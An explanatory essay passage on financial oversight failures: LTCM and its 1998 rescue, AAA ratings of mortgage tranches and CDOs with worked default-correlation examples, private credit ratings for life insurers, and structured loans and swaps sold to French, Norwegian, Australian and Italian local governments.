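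The Working Group found that people at some banks departed from sound written policies under pressure to make profits. The lenders' failure to act therefore looks the most serious of the four failures of oversight. Nobody told them LTCM's total positions, and their measure of exposure was misleading because it subtracted the collateral and came out close to zero. But they knew they didn't have the totals, and they needed no mathematics to refuse credit to a borrower that wouldn't disclose its debts.

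### Regulators who each saw one industry

Bank regulators examined each bank's largest credit exposures after subtracting collateral, and LTCM was not among the largest at any of the firms. The Federal Reserve surveyed several big banks about hedge funds in late 1997 and early 1998 and concluded that their procedures were adequate, but its examiners did not check what the banks actually did. In August 1998, the SEC heard about LTCM's troubles from people in the market. When it asked the brokers it supervised, it learned that any dealings with the fund were in affiliated companies outside its authority. At four large securities firms, assets held outside the regulated broker grew from 22% of the total in 1994 to 41% in 1998.

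Among the regulators, the CFTC came closest to detecting the danger. In March 1998 it received LTCM's accounts for the previous year, which showed leverage of 28 to 1 and more than $1 trillion of derivatives. The CFTC reviewed more than 1,000 such statements each year. Its staff checked the accounts for breaches of the rules and found none, and it had no power to decide whether a fund was taking too much risk. It did not pass the accounts on to other agencies. GAO found that none of the agencies thought its information was important enough to share. GAO also conceded that full cooperation might not have been enough, partly because the agencies relied on measures of exposure that subtracted collateral.

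The regulators had been counting on the lenders. Days before officials visited LTCM in September, Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a House committee that hedge funds "were strongly regulated by those who lend the money."

### The rescue, and whether the Fed should have arranged it

The officials went to Connecticut on Sunday, September 20. Two evenings later, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called in executives from more than a dozen firms. Warren Buffett, Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG then offered to buy the portfolio, in a deal that would have removed Meriwether's team from control. Meriwether said he could not get his investors' approval in time. On September 23, fourteen firms agreed to put about $3.6 billion into LTCM in return for 90% of it. Bear Stearns refused to join. The existing owners kept stakes worth about $400 million, a tenth of their recent value.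 The new owners had sold off the portfolio by December 1999.

The New York Fed hosted the rescue talks and strongly encouraged a deal but contributed no money. Critics still objected. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999) sets out their argument that a small partnership speculating for the wealthy should bear its own losses, and that other firms will take bigger risks if they expect the government to reduce their losses. The House Committee on Banking and Financial Services' *The President's Working Group Study on Hedge Funds* (1999) records a hearing at which the committee's chairman, James Leach, said that officials had never before treated anything but an insured bank as too big to fail.

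William McDonough, president of the New York Fed, argued that a default would have led dozens of firms to close out hundreds of billions of dollars of trades at once, and that some markets might have stopped working for a day or longer. The lenders' solvency was not his main worry, and regulators told GAO that direct losses would not have bankrupted LTCM's major creditors. Tepper and Borowiecki (2014) partly support him, finding that a forced sale of the portfolio threatened to destabilize some markets, notably those for bank funding and share volatility. However, Tepper had a New York Fed address. The threat the paper describes is also smaller than the harm to whole economies that Greenspan had described as possible.

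The argument that the rescue created bad incentives is weak for fund managers but stronger for lenders. The partners' stakes fell from $1.6 billion early in the year to $30 million, and few people would take more risk in the hope of a rescue on those terms. The lenders put their own money at risk in the rescue, but they avoided a chaotic default, and a bank that expects the Fed to organize the creditors next time has less reason to ask what else a client owes. Arranging the rescue seems defensible given what officials knew that week, but their system of oversight depended on lenders' fear of losses, and they had just helped lenders avoid some.

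### Why lenders kept the job

The Working Group recommended in April 1999 that large hedge funds publish quarterly reports with a risk measure such as value at risk, and that public companies disclose their exposure to highly leveraged institutions. It wanted the SEC, the CFTC and the Treasury to be able to demand information from brokers' unregulated affiliates, a proposal that Greenspan declined to endorse. It also wanted clearer rights for a failed firm's counterparties to cancel their contracts, offset gains against losses and sell collateral without waiting for a bankruptcy court. It did not recommend limits on hedge funds' leverage, reasoning that direct regulation would be costly and might drive the funds offshore.

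GAO went further that October, suggesting that Congress consider letting the SEC and the CFTC examine the affiliates, set their capital requirements and punish violations. It also told the regulators to find better ways of assessing risks that cross industries.

Congress enacted little of this. The House passed the bankruptcy provisions in May 1999, but they became law only in 2005. They made lenders safer without giving them more information about their clients. An amendment to a Senate banking bill would have put some hedge funds under the rules for mutual funds. The bill became the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act later in 1999, but the act neither included this requirement nor made SEC supervision of brokers' affiliates compulsory. A 2000 law kept most privately negotiated derivatives between large institutions outside the CFTC's control. Most large hedge fund managers did not have to register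 with the SEC until after the 2008 crisis.

Part of the reason was that the rescue had worked. No public money had been lost and no lender had failed, so Congress could justify legislation only with a forecast of disaster. Legislators also doubted that officials could do better than banks. Leach told the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services that government lacked the ability to control such markets or to understand them in detail. He had some reason to think so, because LTCM's partners persistently refused to explain their trading to his committee in public. But the banks had not understood the fund either, and the Working Group itself observed that each firm tries to protect its own capital but has no reason to limit its risks for the sake of the others.

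The lenders tightened their terms after the crisis but had begun to loosen them again by the time the Working Group reported, seven months after the rescue. In 2021 several large banks lost billions of dollars on a single client, Archegos, whose total positions they had not known.

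## Credit ratings as a substitute for judgment before 2008

LTCM's lenders relied on the reputation of its partners. In the following decade, investors in American mortgages relied on three rating agencies: Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. The agencies had long graded the debts of companies and governments, and fewer than 1% of company issues had the highest grade, AAA. Banks also made structured securities by pooling loans and dividing up the payments, and about 60% of these were rated AAA, according to *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009). By mid-2007, the United States alone had 37,000 AAA-rated structured issues.

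### How risky loans became AAA securities

To turn mortgages into securities, a bank sold a pool of them to a separate company, which paid for them by selling tranches, or layers that took losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche bore the first losses until it was worthless, then the mezzanine tranche did the same, and the senior tranche lost money only after both were wiped out.

Coval and colleagues explain the effect with two $1 loans, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The junior tranche pays $1 only if neither loan defaults, and the senior tranche pays $1 unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the junior tranche fails 19% of the time and the senior tranche 1% (10% × 10%). The senior tranche holds half the money and is ten times less likely to fail than either loan. If the loans always default together, the senior tranche fails 10% of the time and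 is no safer than either loan.

Mezzanine tranches of mortgage securities, mostly rated BBB or A, became hard to sell. One banker told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Wall Street had "created the investor" for them, meaning the collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. A CDO bought such tranches from many mortgage securities, pooled them and issued its own tranches, most of which the rating agencies rated AAA.

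The two-loan example shows how this could look reasonable. The junior tranche fails 19% of the time. Combining it with the junior tranche of another, independent pool makes it possible to create a new senior tranche that fails only when both junior tranches fail, which happens 3.6% of the time (19% × 19%). The new tranche looks safer than the original loans, although it is backed entirely by the riskier halves of the two pools.

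To judge a CDO, a director would have had to examine the many thousands of loans behind dozens of mortgage securities. The rating made that seem unnecessary because the agencies graded CDOs on the same scale as company bonds. Anyone who knew how rarely AAA companies default could assume that an AAA tranche was as safe. The grade reassured bank boards, as well as town councils that bought rated products.

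### Ratings in law

Many buyers also had to use ratings. According to Coval and colleagues, international capital rules let banks hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade securities (BBB− or better). A bank could therefore hold twice as much in AAA securities with the same capital, and a slightly higher yield on an AAA tranche made it very attractive. Laws or investment mandates often restricted pension funds and insurers to highly rated debt.

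*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that regulatory requirements based on credit ratings put pressure on the rating agencies to inflate them. It also found that the law barred the SEC from overseeing the substance of the agencies' models. Regulators had thus written the opinions of private companies into their rules, though no public body could check how the companies reached them.

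### One tranche under four assumptions

In a hypothetical pool of 100 equal loans, each loan has a 5% chance of defaulting over ten years, and the senior tranche loses money only if more than 15 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss to the senior tranche is about 0.004%, or one in 27,000.

Borrowers in the same economy don't default independently. The agencies' standard models gave each borrower a score with a part that everyone shares, representing the economy, and a part of the borrower's own:

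Score = √ρ × economy + √(1 − ρ) × own luck

Both parts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The symbol ρ stands for the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. A borrower with a 5% chance of default defaults when the score falls in the lowest 5% of its range. In a very large pool the borrowers' own luck averages out, so the share of loans that default depends only on the economy. The chance that more than a share x of the loans default is then:

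Chance = Φ( [Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x)] ÷ √ρ )

Here p is each loan's chance of default, Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ works backwards from a share to that number. With p = 5%, x = 15% and ρ = 0.2:

Φ( [−1.645 − 0.894 × (−1.036)] ÷ 0.447 ) = Φ(−1.61) ≈ 5.4%

In words, more than 15% of the loans default whenever the economy is at least 1.6 standard deviations worse than average. The large-pool formula is only an approximation for 100 loans, but a close enough one to show the scale of the change:

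| Default chance of each loan | Correlation | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.004% |
| 10% | 0 | 4% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 5.4% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 21% |

In Fitch's records, which Coval and colleagues reproduce, AAA company bonds have a ten-year default rate of 0.19%. Measured against Fitch's default rates, the tranche is far safer than AAA under the first assumption, close to the bottom of investment grade under the third, and junk under the fourth.

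Nobody could have estimated the inputs well enough to choose among these rows. New subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with weak credit records, grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so most of the loans had short histories from years when house prices were rising. In the model above, loans with a true default chance of 10% default at a rate of only 2.7% when the economy is one standard deviation better than average, while loans with a 5% chance default at a rate of 3.3% in an average economy. An analyst with data from a boom could easily have mistaken the worse loans for the better ones. Correlation is even harder to estimate because it shows up mainly in bad times, and the subprime data included no national fall in house prices.

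Coval and colleagues tested how far such errors spread. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of default over five years, and then built a CDO from the 40 mezzanine tranches. The CDO's mezzanine tranche earned a AAA rating. When they raised the bonds' default chance to 7.5%, its rating fell to the BBB range, and at 10% it lost half of its expected payoff. Tripling the assumed correlation reduced the expected payoff by a quarter. The senior tranches of the original pools were much less sensitive. Doubling the default chance to 10% reduced their expected payoff by only 0.01%, though they would no longer have been rated AAA. Most of the fragility therefore came from the second round of pooling and dividing.

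Even an accurate rating would not have shown when a default was likely. A company can default in a good year because of its own bad luck, but a senior tranche fails almost only when the whole economy does badly. Investors should demand a higher yield for that risk, since the loss comes when they can least afford it. The slightly higher yields on AAA tranches looked like a bargain, but Coval and colleagues think they were too low for the risk.

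### Could a buyer with all the data detect a rigged CDO?

More data would have helped with the inputs. But Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) argue that even with complete data, a buyer might be unable to tell whether a seller had cheated. Their working paper, *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, first circulated in 2009.

In the model, a seller owns many classes of loans, such as mortgages from one region to borrowers with similar credit scores. A few classes are "lemons", whose loans will all default. The buyer knows roughly how many lemons to expect but not which classes they are. The seller packages the loans into many CDOs and publishes a full list of the loans in each.

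If the seller mixes the loans at random, every CDO gets a few lemons and they do little harm. A dishonest seller concentrates them in some of the CDOs, where surprisingly few are enough to do harm. For example, a CDO might hold 100 loans, each with a 50% chance of default, and pay nothing if more than 60 default. It fails about 1.8% of the time. Replacing ten of the loans with lemons raises the failure rate to about 12%.

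A buyer with unlimited computing power could check whether any possible set of lemon classes turned up too often in the same CDOs. With 100 lemon classes out of 1,000, there are more than 10¹³⁹ sets to check. Arora and colleagues show that for CDOs built from other CDOs, the buyer's loss from lemons can rise from almost nothing to the maximum possible when the buyer can't run this check. For ordinary tranched CDOs the loss is much smaller, which limits what the theory can explain about 2008.

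The argument depends on the unproved assumption that no fast method can tell a random arrangement of loans from one with a hidden cluster of this kind, which computer scientists call a planted dense subgraph. "Fast" means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The assumption has to hold for typical portfolios, because a seller gains nothing if only a few unusual ones are hard to check.

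In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a better-known assumption that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve in the worst case (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The refutation does not overturn what Arora and colleagues assume, because the new method for 3-SAT is faster than exponential time but slower than polynomial time. A proof that P equals NP would overturn their assumption by giving polynomial-time methods for both problems, but whether P equals NP remains an open question.

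Research on hidden clusters also favors the assumption. A planted clique is a cluster in which every point connects to every other. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (September 2026) notes that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time method for finding small planted cliques. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) gives evidence that locating a dense subgraph can take far longer than polynomial time, though in a somewhat different setting. So the assumption still stands, but both papers came before the October result. Confidence in the assumption comes partly from a long record of failed attempts, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis had a similar record.

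Sellers before 2008 hardly needed to be so subtle. Goldman Sachs told buyers of a CDO called Hudson that its interests were "aligned" with theirs while it held the entire bet against the CDO, according to the Senate subcommittee's summary of its findings, *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011). The bank had also chosen and priced the assets. Buyers could have asked for the seller's position without solving any hard problem. Arora and colleagues also show that, at least in their simple model, a seller can design the contracts so that tampering is unprofitable. Regulators could require such contracts for products too complicated to check.

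### The record

As house prices fell and many borrowers defaulted, Moody's and Standard & Poor's began mass downgrades of mortgage securities in July 2007. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which counted a different set of securities, reported that the agencies cut over 90% of the AAA ratings from 2006 and 2007 to junk. The downgrades to junk included all 75 AAA securities issued in 2006 from the loans of the subprime lender Long Beach.

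Of 30 AAA tranches from mortgage and similar CDOs that Merrill Lynch sold in 2007, 27 had fallen to junk by the summer of 2008. In August 2008, an index of subprime tranches originally rated BBB, the kind of tranche many CDOs were built from, was trading at about 5 cents on the dollar.

The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig doubt the usual conclusion that bad ratings were a major cause of the crisis. They followed the payments on mortgage securities and found that those rated AAA had lost an average of only 2.3% by 2013. AAA securities backed by subprime mortgages did particularly well. They call the misrating of AAA securities modest.

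Both sets of figures can be right, because an agency may cut a tranche to junk when it thinks a small loss is likely. An average loss of 2.3% is mild for a housing crash but high for AAA. If a defaulting security loses half its value, a 2.3% loss implies a default rate of 4.6%, which lies between BBB and BBB− on Fitch's ten-year scale. Ospina and Uhlig also studied mortgage securities rather than CDOs, which were the most fragile in the simulations by Coval and colleagues. Their evidence weakens the claim that AAA mortgage securities were mostly worthless, but it is much less useful for judging whether a leveraged bank should have treated them as almost free of risk. At leverage of 30 to 1, a 3.4% fall in the market value of a bank's assets is enough to ruin it, even if the borrowers eventually pay.

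### Conflicts, bad models and willing buyers

The best-known explanation is that the sellers of the securities chose and paid the agencies. Agencies charged up to $135,000 to rate a mortgage security and up to $750,000 for a CDO, and a bank unhappy with a rating could take its next deal to a rival. By 2006 structured credit brought in 44% of Moody's revenue. The subcommittee published emails in which agency staff discussed adjusting numbers "to preserve market share". Coval and colleagues quote an SEC investigation that found an analyst had written that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

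But companies had also paid for their own ratings for decades without a comparable disaster. In 2005, a committee at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, looked at structured credit and thought the conflict of interest was no worse there, because agencies had reputations to protect. It overestimated how much this would restrain them while fees were growing so fast.

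The models also had flaws that had little to do with correlation formulas. In March 2007, staff at the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch on a conference call what drove its ratings. Fitch answered that its model used borrowers' credit scores and assumed that house prices would keep rising by a few percent a year. It said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for long, and would break down completely if they fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period, when the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches. Any director could have asked the same questions without knowing any mathematics, and the answers were enough to cast doubt on the ratings.

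Standard & Poor's later said that, like many others, it had failed to foresee the speed and extent of the housing downturn, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. That is a fair defense of a forecast, but a weaker defense of a rating, which was supposed to hold up even if forecasts were wrong. In *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010), Raiter, who ran the firm's mortgage ratings until 2005, put the lack of SEC oversight first among the reasons for the agencies' failure. He also testified that management would not pay for a better model because the firm already rated over 90% of the market, so a better one would not add revenue. If he was right, commercial incentives were partly responsible for the bad models.

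The third explanation is that buyers wanted a high rating more than an accurate one. A banker who needed AAA to reduce capital requirements, or a fund manager whose mandate required it, gained little from learning that a tranche deserved BBB. This helps explain why so few of them asked Fitch's questions, and why a higher yield on supposedly riskless debt attracted buyers instead of worrying them. Their overseers saw a misleading measure that many buyers had reasons not to challenge.

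### Private ratings after the reforms

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations and use other standards of creditworthiness. Bank regulators replaced the ratings-based capital charge on tranches with a formula that uses a tranche's place in the order of losses and the share of loans in arrears. But the states regulate insurance, and their capital rules for insurers still depend on ratings.

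This matters because life insurers now buy a lot of private credit, loans that do not trade on public markets. Much of it carries private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer and selected investors. Life insurers' holdings of such debt grew tenfold to $478 billion by 2025, about 8% of the assets behind their ordinary policies, according to *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026).

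A reform probably encouraged the growth. Until 2021, an insurer needed $390,000 of capital against $100 million of bonds whether they were rated AAA or A−, so it had a reason to buy the riskier ones. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, then replaced its six risk categories with twenty. The charge fell to $160,000 for AAA and rose to $1.02 million for A−. The new charges matched risk more closely if the ratings were accurate, but they also gave insurers more to gain from a generous rating.

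Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, found that the insurers facing the largest increases in capital charges moved furthest into privately rated bonds. Among bonds that the same company issued in the same quarter, those with private ratings had capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower, or $1.9 million less on $100 million of bonds. Adjusting for inflated private ratings removed about half of the fall in risk that the reform seemed to have achieved.

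Drexler and Polacek found that bonds with a private investment-grade rating defaulted at 0.43% a year between 2021 and 2025, against 0.09% for publicly rated ones. Among lower-rated bonds there was almost no difference. Investors had demanded higher yields on the privately rated bonds, partly because these are hard to sell. Once Drexler and Polacek accounted for yield, the private rating added almost no information about the chance of default. Investors seem to have priced the risk correctly, while regulators set capital requirements using a grade that investors did not trust.

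Investors usually pay for these ratings, so having buyers pay instead of sellers would not by itself prevent inflated ratings. A grade's value to whoever needs it under the rules seems to matter at least as much as who pays for it. The 2026 evidence makes the third explanation for the failures before 2008 look stronger than it did then, although competition among agencies also contributes. In October 2025 the BIS warned that smaller agencies may face commercial pressure to give favorable scores, according to *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (2025).

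The sums are still modest. A Columbia Business School study estimated that life insurers may need up to $4.5 billion more capital, as Institutional Investor reported. The rating agency KBRA, which has an interest in the question, replied in *Private Credit* by pointing to the industry's total capital of $753 billion, of which $4.5 billion is 0.6%. However, the loss rates come from fairly good years, which was also the trouble with the subprime data, and some insurers hold far more than the average. At Everlake, which the investment firm Blackstone owns, privately rated assets are 36% of the portfolio, according to the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?*

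Regulators have been slow to challenge the agencies. The NAIC published a report on inflated private ratings in 2024 and withdrew it in May 2025 after a dispute among the agencies. Since January 2026, state regulators and NAIC staff have been able to contest a rating they find unreasonable. They may consider whether the bond yields more than others with the same grade, a sign that investors may doubt the rating. That test would have flagged many AAA tranches before 2007. In September the NAIC turned to further checks on ratings and valuations (Rodriguez, 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*). The same month, *Buyout firms are slicing their debt to try to get cautious insurance* (Sellers, 2026) described private equity funds that had begun dividing their own debt into tranches to attract insurers.

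## Public bodies that bought derivatives they did not understand

Between about 1990 and 2008, banks also sold derivatives to town councils, counties and public hospitals. Unlike the banks and insurers that bought AAA tranches, many of these public bodies had no staff who worked in financial markets. Dexia, a bank that specialized in lending to local government, sold derivatives to 37 French towns with fewer than 1,000 inhabitants. In France such a contract normally needed the signature of the mayor or another elected leader, whereas Orange County's supervisors had left the investing to a treasurer.

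### A loan tied to the Swiss franc

French local governments took out about €30 billion of structured loans, which charge a low fixed rate for the first few years and then a rate that depends on some market price. Pérignon and Vallée (2016), in *The Political Economy of Financial Innovation*, describe a typical one. It lasts 15 years and charges 2% for the first three. After that it charges 2% plus a surcharge that depends on S, the number of Swiss francs that one dollar buys:

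Surcharge = (1 − S) ÷ S, or zero if S is above 1

Since 1 ÷ S is the price of a franc in dollars, the borrower pays one extra percentage point of interest for every cent a franc costs above $1. At S = 1.10, a franc costs $0.91 and the interest rate is 2%, or €200,000 a year on a €10 million loan. At S = 0.80, the exchange rate in July 2011, a franc costs $1.25 and the interest rate is 27%, or €2.7 million a year.

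That surcharge equals the payoff of a call option on the franc, here a right to buy francs at a dollar each. The council had in effect sold the bank twelve such options, one for each year from the fourth to the fifteenth. The bank paid for them by lowering the loan's interest rate, but kept part of their value as a markup. Pérignon and Vallée put the markup at around 5% of the loan, based on what they call anecdotal evidence. On a €10 million loan, the council would have sold the options for €500,000 less than they were worth.

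Suppose an ordinary loan would have cost 4%. Ignoring repayments, the council saves €200,000 in each year that the franc stays below a dollar. One year at S = 0.80 costs it €2.3 million more than the ordinary loan, which cancels more than eleven years of savings. Most of these loans had no cap on the rate.

The danger was sometimes visible in the contract. One contract included a graph, signed by borrower and lender, on which the interest rate rose above 30%. The graph also marked the lowest exchange rate on record, 1.1285 francs to the dollar, compared with 1.44 on the day of signing, which probably made the highest interest rates look unlikely. Bernard Chesneau, the mayor of Thouaré-sur-Loire, told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that his town had received similar reassurance. Before he took office, it had moved €4 million of debt into a Dexia loan that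 depended on a euro buying more than 1.44 francs, and it had been told that the exchange rate could not fall below that. A witness for another lender told the Assemblée that the franc had seemed safe because it had always been stable.

By the end of 2009, Dexia's customers had unrealized losses of about €4 billion on €23.7 billion of structured loans. The median user's loss was 6% of a year's tax revenue, but among the heaviest users of currency-linked loans it was 222%. The Swiss franc then rose a good deal further. Lyon eventually paid €425 million to get out of loans with a face value of €217 million.

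### What the politicians knew

Many local politicians said afterwards that they had not understood the loans. A deputy mayor of Saint-Étienne testified that he could not read the information he received because he was not a financial expert. Another witness told the Assemblée nationale that franc-linked loans were practically impossible to understand. If these accounts are accurate, this was the second of the four failures, in which the overseers heard about the risk but could not judge it.

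Pérignon and Vallée think many politicians knew more than that. They had data on the debts of 293 of the largest local governments at the end of 2007, 72% of which used structured loans. They also had Dexia's records of its structured loans to 2,741 public bodies, which the newspaper Libération had published after a leak.

The most indebted quarter of the large governments were more than twice as likely to use structured loans as the least indebted quarter. To check whether debt was the cause, the two economists looked at floods, which damage roads and buildings and so force a town to borrow no matter who runs it. Flooded towns had more debt, and the extra debt made them more likely to take out structured loans. Among the large governments, structured loans also made up a bigger share of the debt where debt was high, so the more indebted ones were not more likely to use them simply because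 they had more loans of every kind.

Elections also influenced the use of structured loans. Politicians in contested towns were 8% more likely to use them than those in party strongholds. Towns and counties voted in March 2008, while hospitals, social housing bodies and regions did not. Relative to those bodies, towns and counties were about 10% more likely to sign a structured loan in the months before the vote than in the months after. This comparison accounts for the general fall in sales during the financial crisis, unless towns reacted to the crisis faster than hospitals.

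French accounting rules made the loans useful to mayors with budget problems. Local governments may not borrow to cover running costs, and interest counts as a running cost, so a low starting rate helped balance the budget without higher taxes or spending cuts. The accounts showed only the interest paid that year. Nobody had to disclose the options or their market value, and the voters who were supposed to oversee the mayor were not told about them. Banks asked for no collateral, so there were no margin calls for voters to notice. By some accounts, the fixed-rate period often lasted until the end of the politician's term.

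Larger cities bought more derivatives than small towns, and among towns of similar size, mayors from professions that require a degree bought more than other mayors. This is decent evidence against the idea that banks mainly exploited ignorance, since small towns with less educated mayors would then have bought the most. But a doctor or a senior civil servant can still be unable to price a currency option, and a mayor needs no mathematics to see that 2% is less than 4% and that the low rate will last past the election. It seems likely that many mayors knowingly pushed a cost into the future without any idea how large it could get.

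The evidence that the loans helped incumbents win re-election is weaker. In a simple comparison, incumbents in towns that took out the loans were no more likely to be re-elected, and those towns raised taxes more than others did. Pérignon and Vallée find more re-elections and smaller tax increases only when they use distance from the nearest Dexia branch to predict which towns took out the loans. But Dexia's branches were mostly in regional capitals, so distance also partly measures how rural a town is. They control for population, but that may not remove the whole difference between rural and urban towns.

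A local government was also 8% more likely to sign a structured loan if a neighbor had done so in the previous quarter. Politicians may have been copying each other, or they may have expected the state to rescue them if enough of them got into trouble. The state did set up a fund in 2014 that paid part of the cost of getting out of these loans, and a tax on banks supplied half of the money. More than 600 local governments had used the fund by 2016.

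Residents still lost out through lower local investment. Fajeau, Ligonnière and Mayol (2025), in *Financial Innovation And Local Governments*, followed 35,000 French municipalities from 2000 to 2018. Those with structured loans invested no differently from the rest before the crisis, but afterwards they cut investment sharply and borrowed less.

### Who bears the loss when a council pleads ignorance

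In 1991 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham had no legal power to enter into swaps. Its contracts were void, and the banks bore the losses. The rule also releases a council that fully understood its swaps and lost money on them.

French towns also challenged 446 of Dexia's loans in court before 2014. A report of the Assemblée nationale describes how courts in Nanterre and Paris cancelled the interest clauses in some contracts on formal grounds and substituted the legal rate, which was close to zero. The contracts had not stated the overall annual cost. A higher court later reversed that approach. By then the state owned most of the loans, so a victory for the towns would have moved the loss to national taxpayers. Banks did worse in Jefferson County, Alabama, which had used swaps on its sewer debt and went bankrupt in 2011.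 J.P. Morgan had given up $647 million in termination fees on those swaps to settle SEC charges over payments to associates of county officials.

Seven Norwegian municipalities put more than $115 million into notes that depended on a Citigroup fund and lost $90 million, according to their lawsuit, described in The Bond Buyer's *Norwegian Cities Left in the Cold*. One of them, Narvik, a town of 18,500, switched off its street lights at night to save money. The fund borrowed at short-term rates to buy long-term American municipal bonds, much as Orange County had done with other bonds, and used swaps as a hedge. Such a hedge helps if municipal bonds fall because all interest rates have risen, but not if municipal bonds alone fall.

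Citigroup won in New York without a trial, according to *Citigroup Wins Motion for Summary Judgment* by Paul, Weiss, the bank's lawyers. The municipalities had bought through Terra Securities, a Norwegian firm that was their broker and financial adviser. Bond Case Briefs' *Municipality of Bremanger v. Citigroup Global Markets Inc* (2013) notes that Citigroup's presentations to Terra contained extensive warnings about risk, so the bank could show that it had warned the municipalities' adviser, whatever the councillors themselves had heard.

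Between November 2006 and June 2007, thirteen Australian councils bought notes called Rembrandt, which the bank ABN Amro had designed and Standard & Poor's had rated AAA. The councils invested A$19 million, according to Mondaq's *Rating agency's duty of care to investors upheld in Australia*. The notes were a leveraged bet that large companies would not default, with a formula that raised the bet after losses. By late 2008 the notes had lost about nine tenths of their value and closed automatically.

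In 2012 the Federal Court of Australia found that Standard & Poor's had been negligent and that both it and ABN Amro had misled the councils, and an appeal court agreed in 2014. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015) calls this probably the first such judgment against a rating agency anywhere. The law firm HFW reports that ABN Amro knew the rating model might be deficient but told investors who asked that it was confident in the model. Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment* records that the councils won about A$15.8 million in damages, most of what they had lost.

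The Australian councils' lack of expertise did not count against them. The court said that their officers "could never have asked the right questions", according to Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims*. A buyer who cannot check a rating has good reason to rely on it. The councils could point to a misleading rating and the firms that had produced it, whereas the Norwegians were suing a bank that had given written warnings.

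### Venice, Turin and the meaning of a hedge

Hundreds of millions of euros still depend on whether Italian cities had the power to sign swaps. English law governs most of the contracts, so English judges have had to work out how Italy's highest courts would rule on a city's powers.

Venice issued a 20-year floating-rate bond in 2002 and entered into an interest-rate swap with Bear Stearns. The swap protected the city if interest rates rose above a ceiling, but Venice had to pay a fixed rate if they fell below a floor. By late 2007 the contract was worth about €8.1 million to Bear Stearns. Venice wanted to extend its bond to 2037, but Bear Stearns would not change the swap to match. Banca Intesa and Dexia paid Bear Stearns the €8.1 million, took its place, and wrote Venice's existing loss into the terms of a longer swap, after which interest rates collapsed.

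In 2020 Italy's Supreme Court ruled, in a case about the town of Cattolica, that local authorities had never had the power to make speculative swaps. It also required the bank and the buyer to agree on the size of the risk, including the contract's market value, "probabilistic scenarios" and hidden costs. In 2022 an English judge relied on that ruling to declare Venice's swaps void. He found that they were speculative and that they were also a form of borrowing, which the Italian constitution allows cities to use only for investment.

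In *Banca Intesa Sanpaolo S.p.A. & Anr -v- Comune di Venezia* (2023), the Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge and held that the swaps were hedges, not borrowing, as Stephenson Harwood's *Venice swaps decision sunk by Court of Appeal (Banca Intesa v Venezia)* (2024) explains. The borrowing point is debatable, at least as economics, because moving an €8.1 million loss into future payments has much the same effect as borrowing that amount.

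Banks have kept winning in England since then, against the provinces of Catanzaro and Brescia and, in June 2026, against Turin. According to the barristers' chambers One Essex Court, the judge in the Turin case found that the city had the power to make its swaps, that its council had repeatedly ratified them, and that Dexia had never agreed to act as its adviser. Turin did not take part in the trial. Solicitors Journal's *Dexia SA v Comune di Torino* reports that the city is still trying to recover about €133 million in the Italian courts. Turin had wanted protection against rising interest rates in 2001, and anyone who fixes a rate loses money if rates fall, so its loss doesn't prove that the swaps were a mistake.

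The Italian courts have also become less favorable to buyers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the Cattolica ruling in two cases brought by companies. A simple hedge can now be valid even if the contract doesn't state its market value, and the bank can explain the risk in other documents. The court also defined "probabilistic scenarios" as the historical returns and volatility used to value the swap, not forecasts of rates, which it said would come close to reading entrails. BonelliErede's *La Cassazione corregge il tiro sui derivati* (2026) welcomes the change, but the firm acted for the banks against Venice and Turin. *Contratti derivati* (2026), by the law firm Legance, is more cautious about whether other judges will follow.

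The court is right that nobody can forecast interest rates for twenty years. But historical data would have reassured the French mayors, since the franc's history was the main reason the loans looked safe. The contract's market value on the day of signing would have been more useful, because it would have shown that the council already had a €500,000 loss on the €10 million loan.

### Protections for public buyers

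Italy banned most derivatives for local authorities in December 2013. France required local governments to list their risky debts from the end of 2010, and in 2013 restricted them to loans with fairly simple interest formulas. Pérignon and Vallée would have preferred disclosure and market valuation to a ban, because voters could then see the cost and councils would stay free to choose.

The effect of these measures is hard to judge. Sales of structured loans in France fell sharply after 2007, years before the new rules, so the rules can't have caused that fall. Old contracts also remained in force after the reforms. The state-owned bank SFIL, which inherited many of Dexia's loans, told the Assemblée nationale around 2015 that it had fully converted 56% of the risky loans into safer ones.

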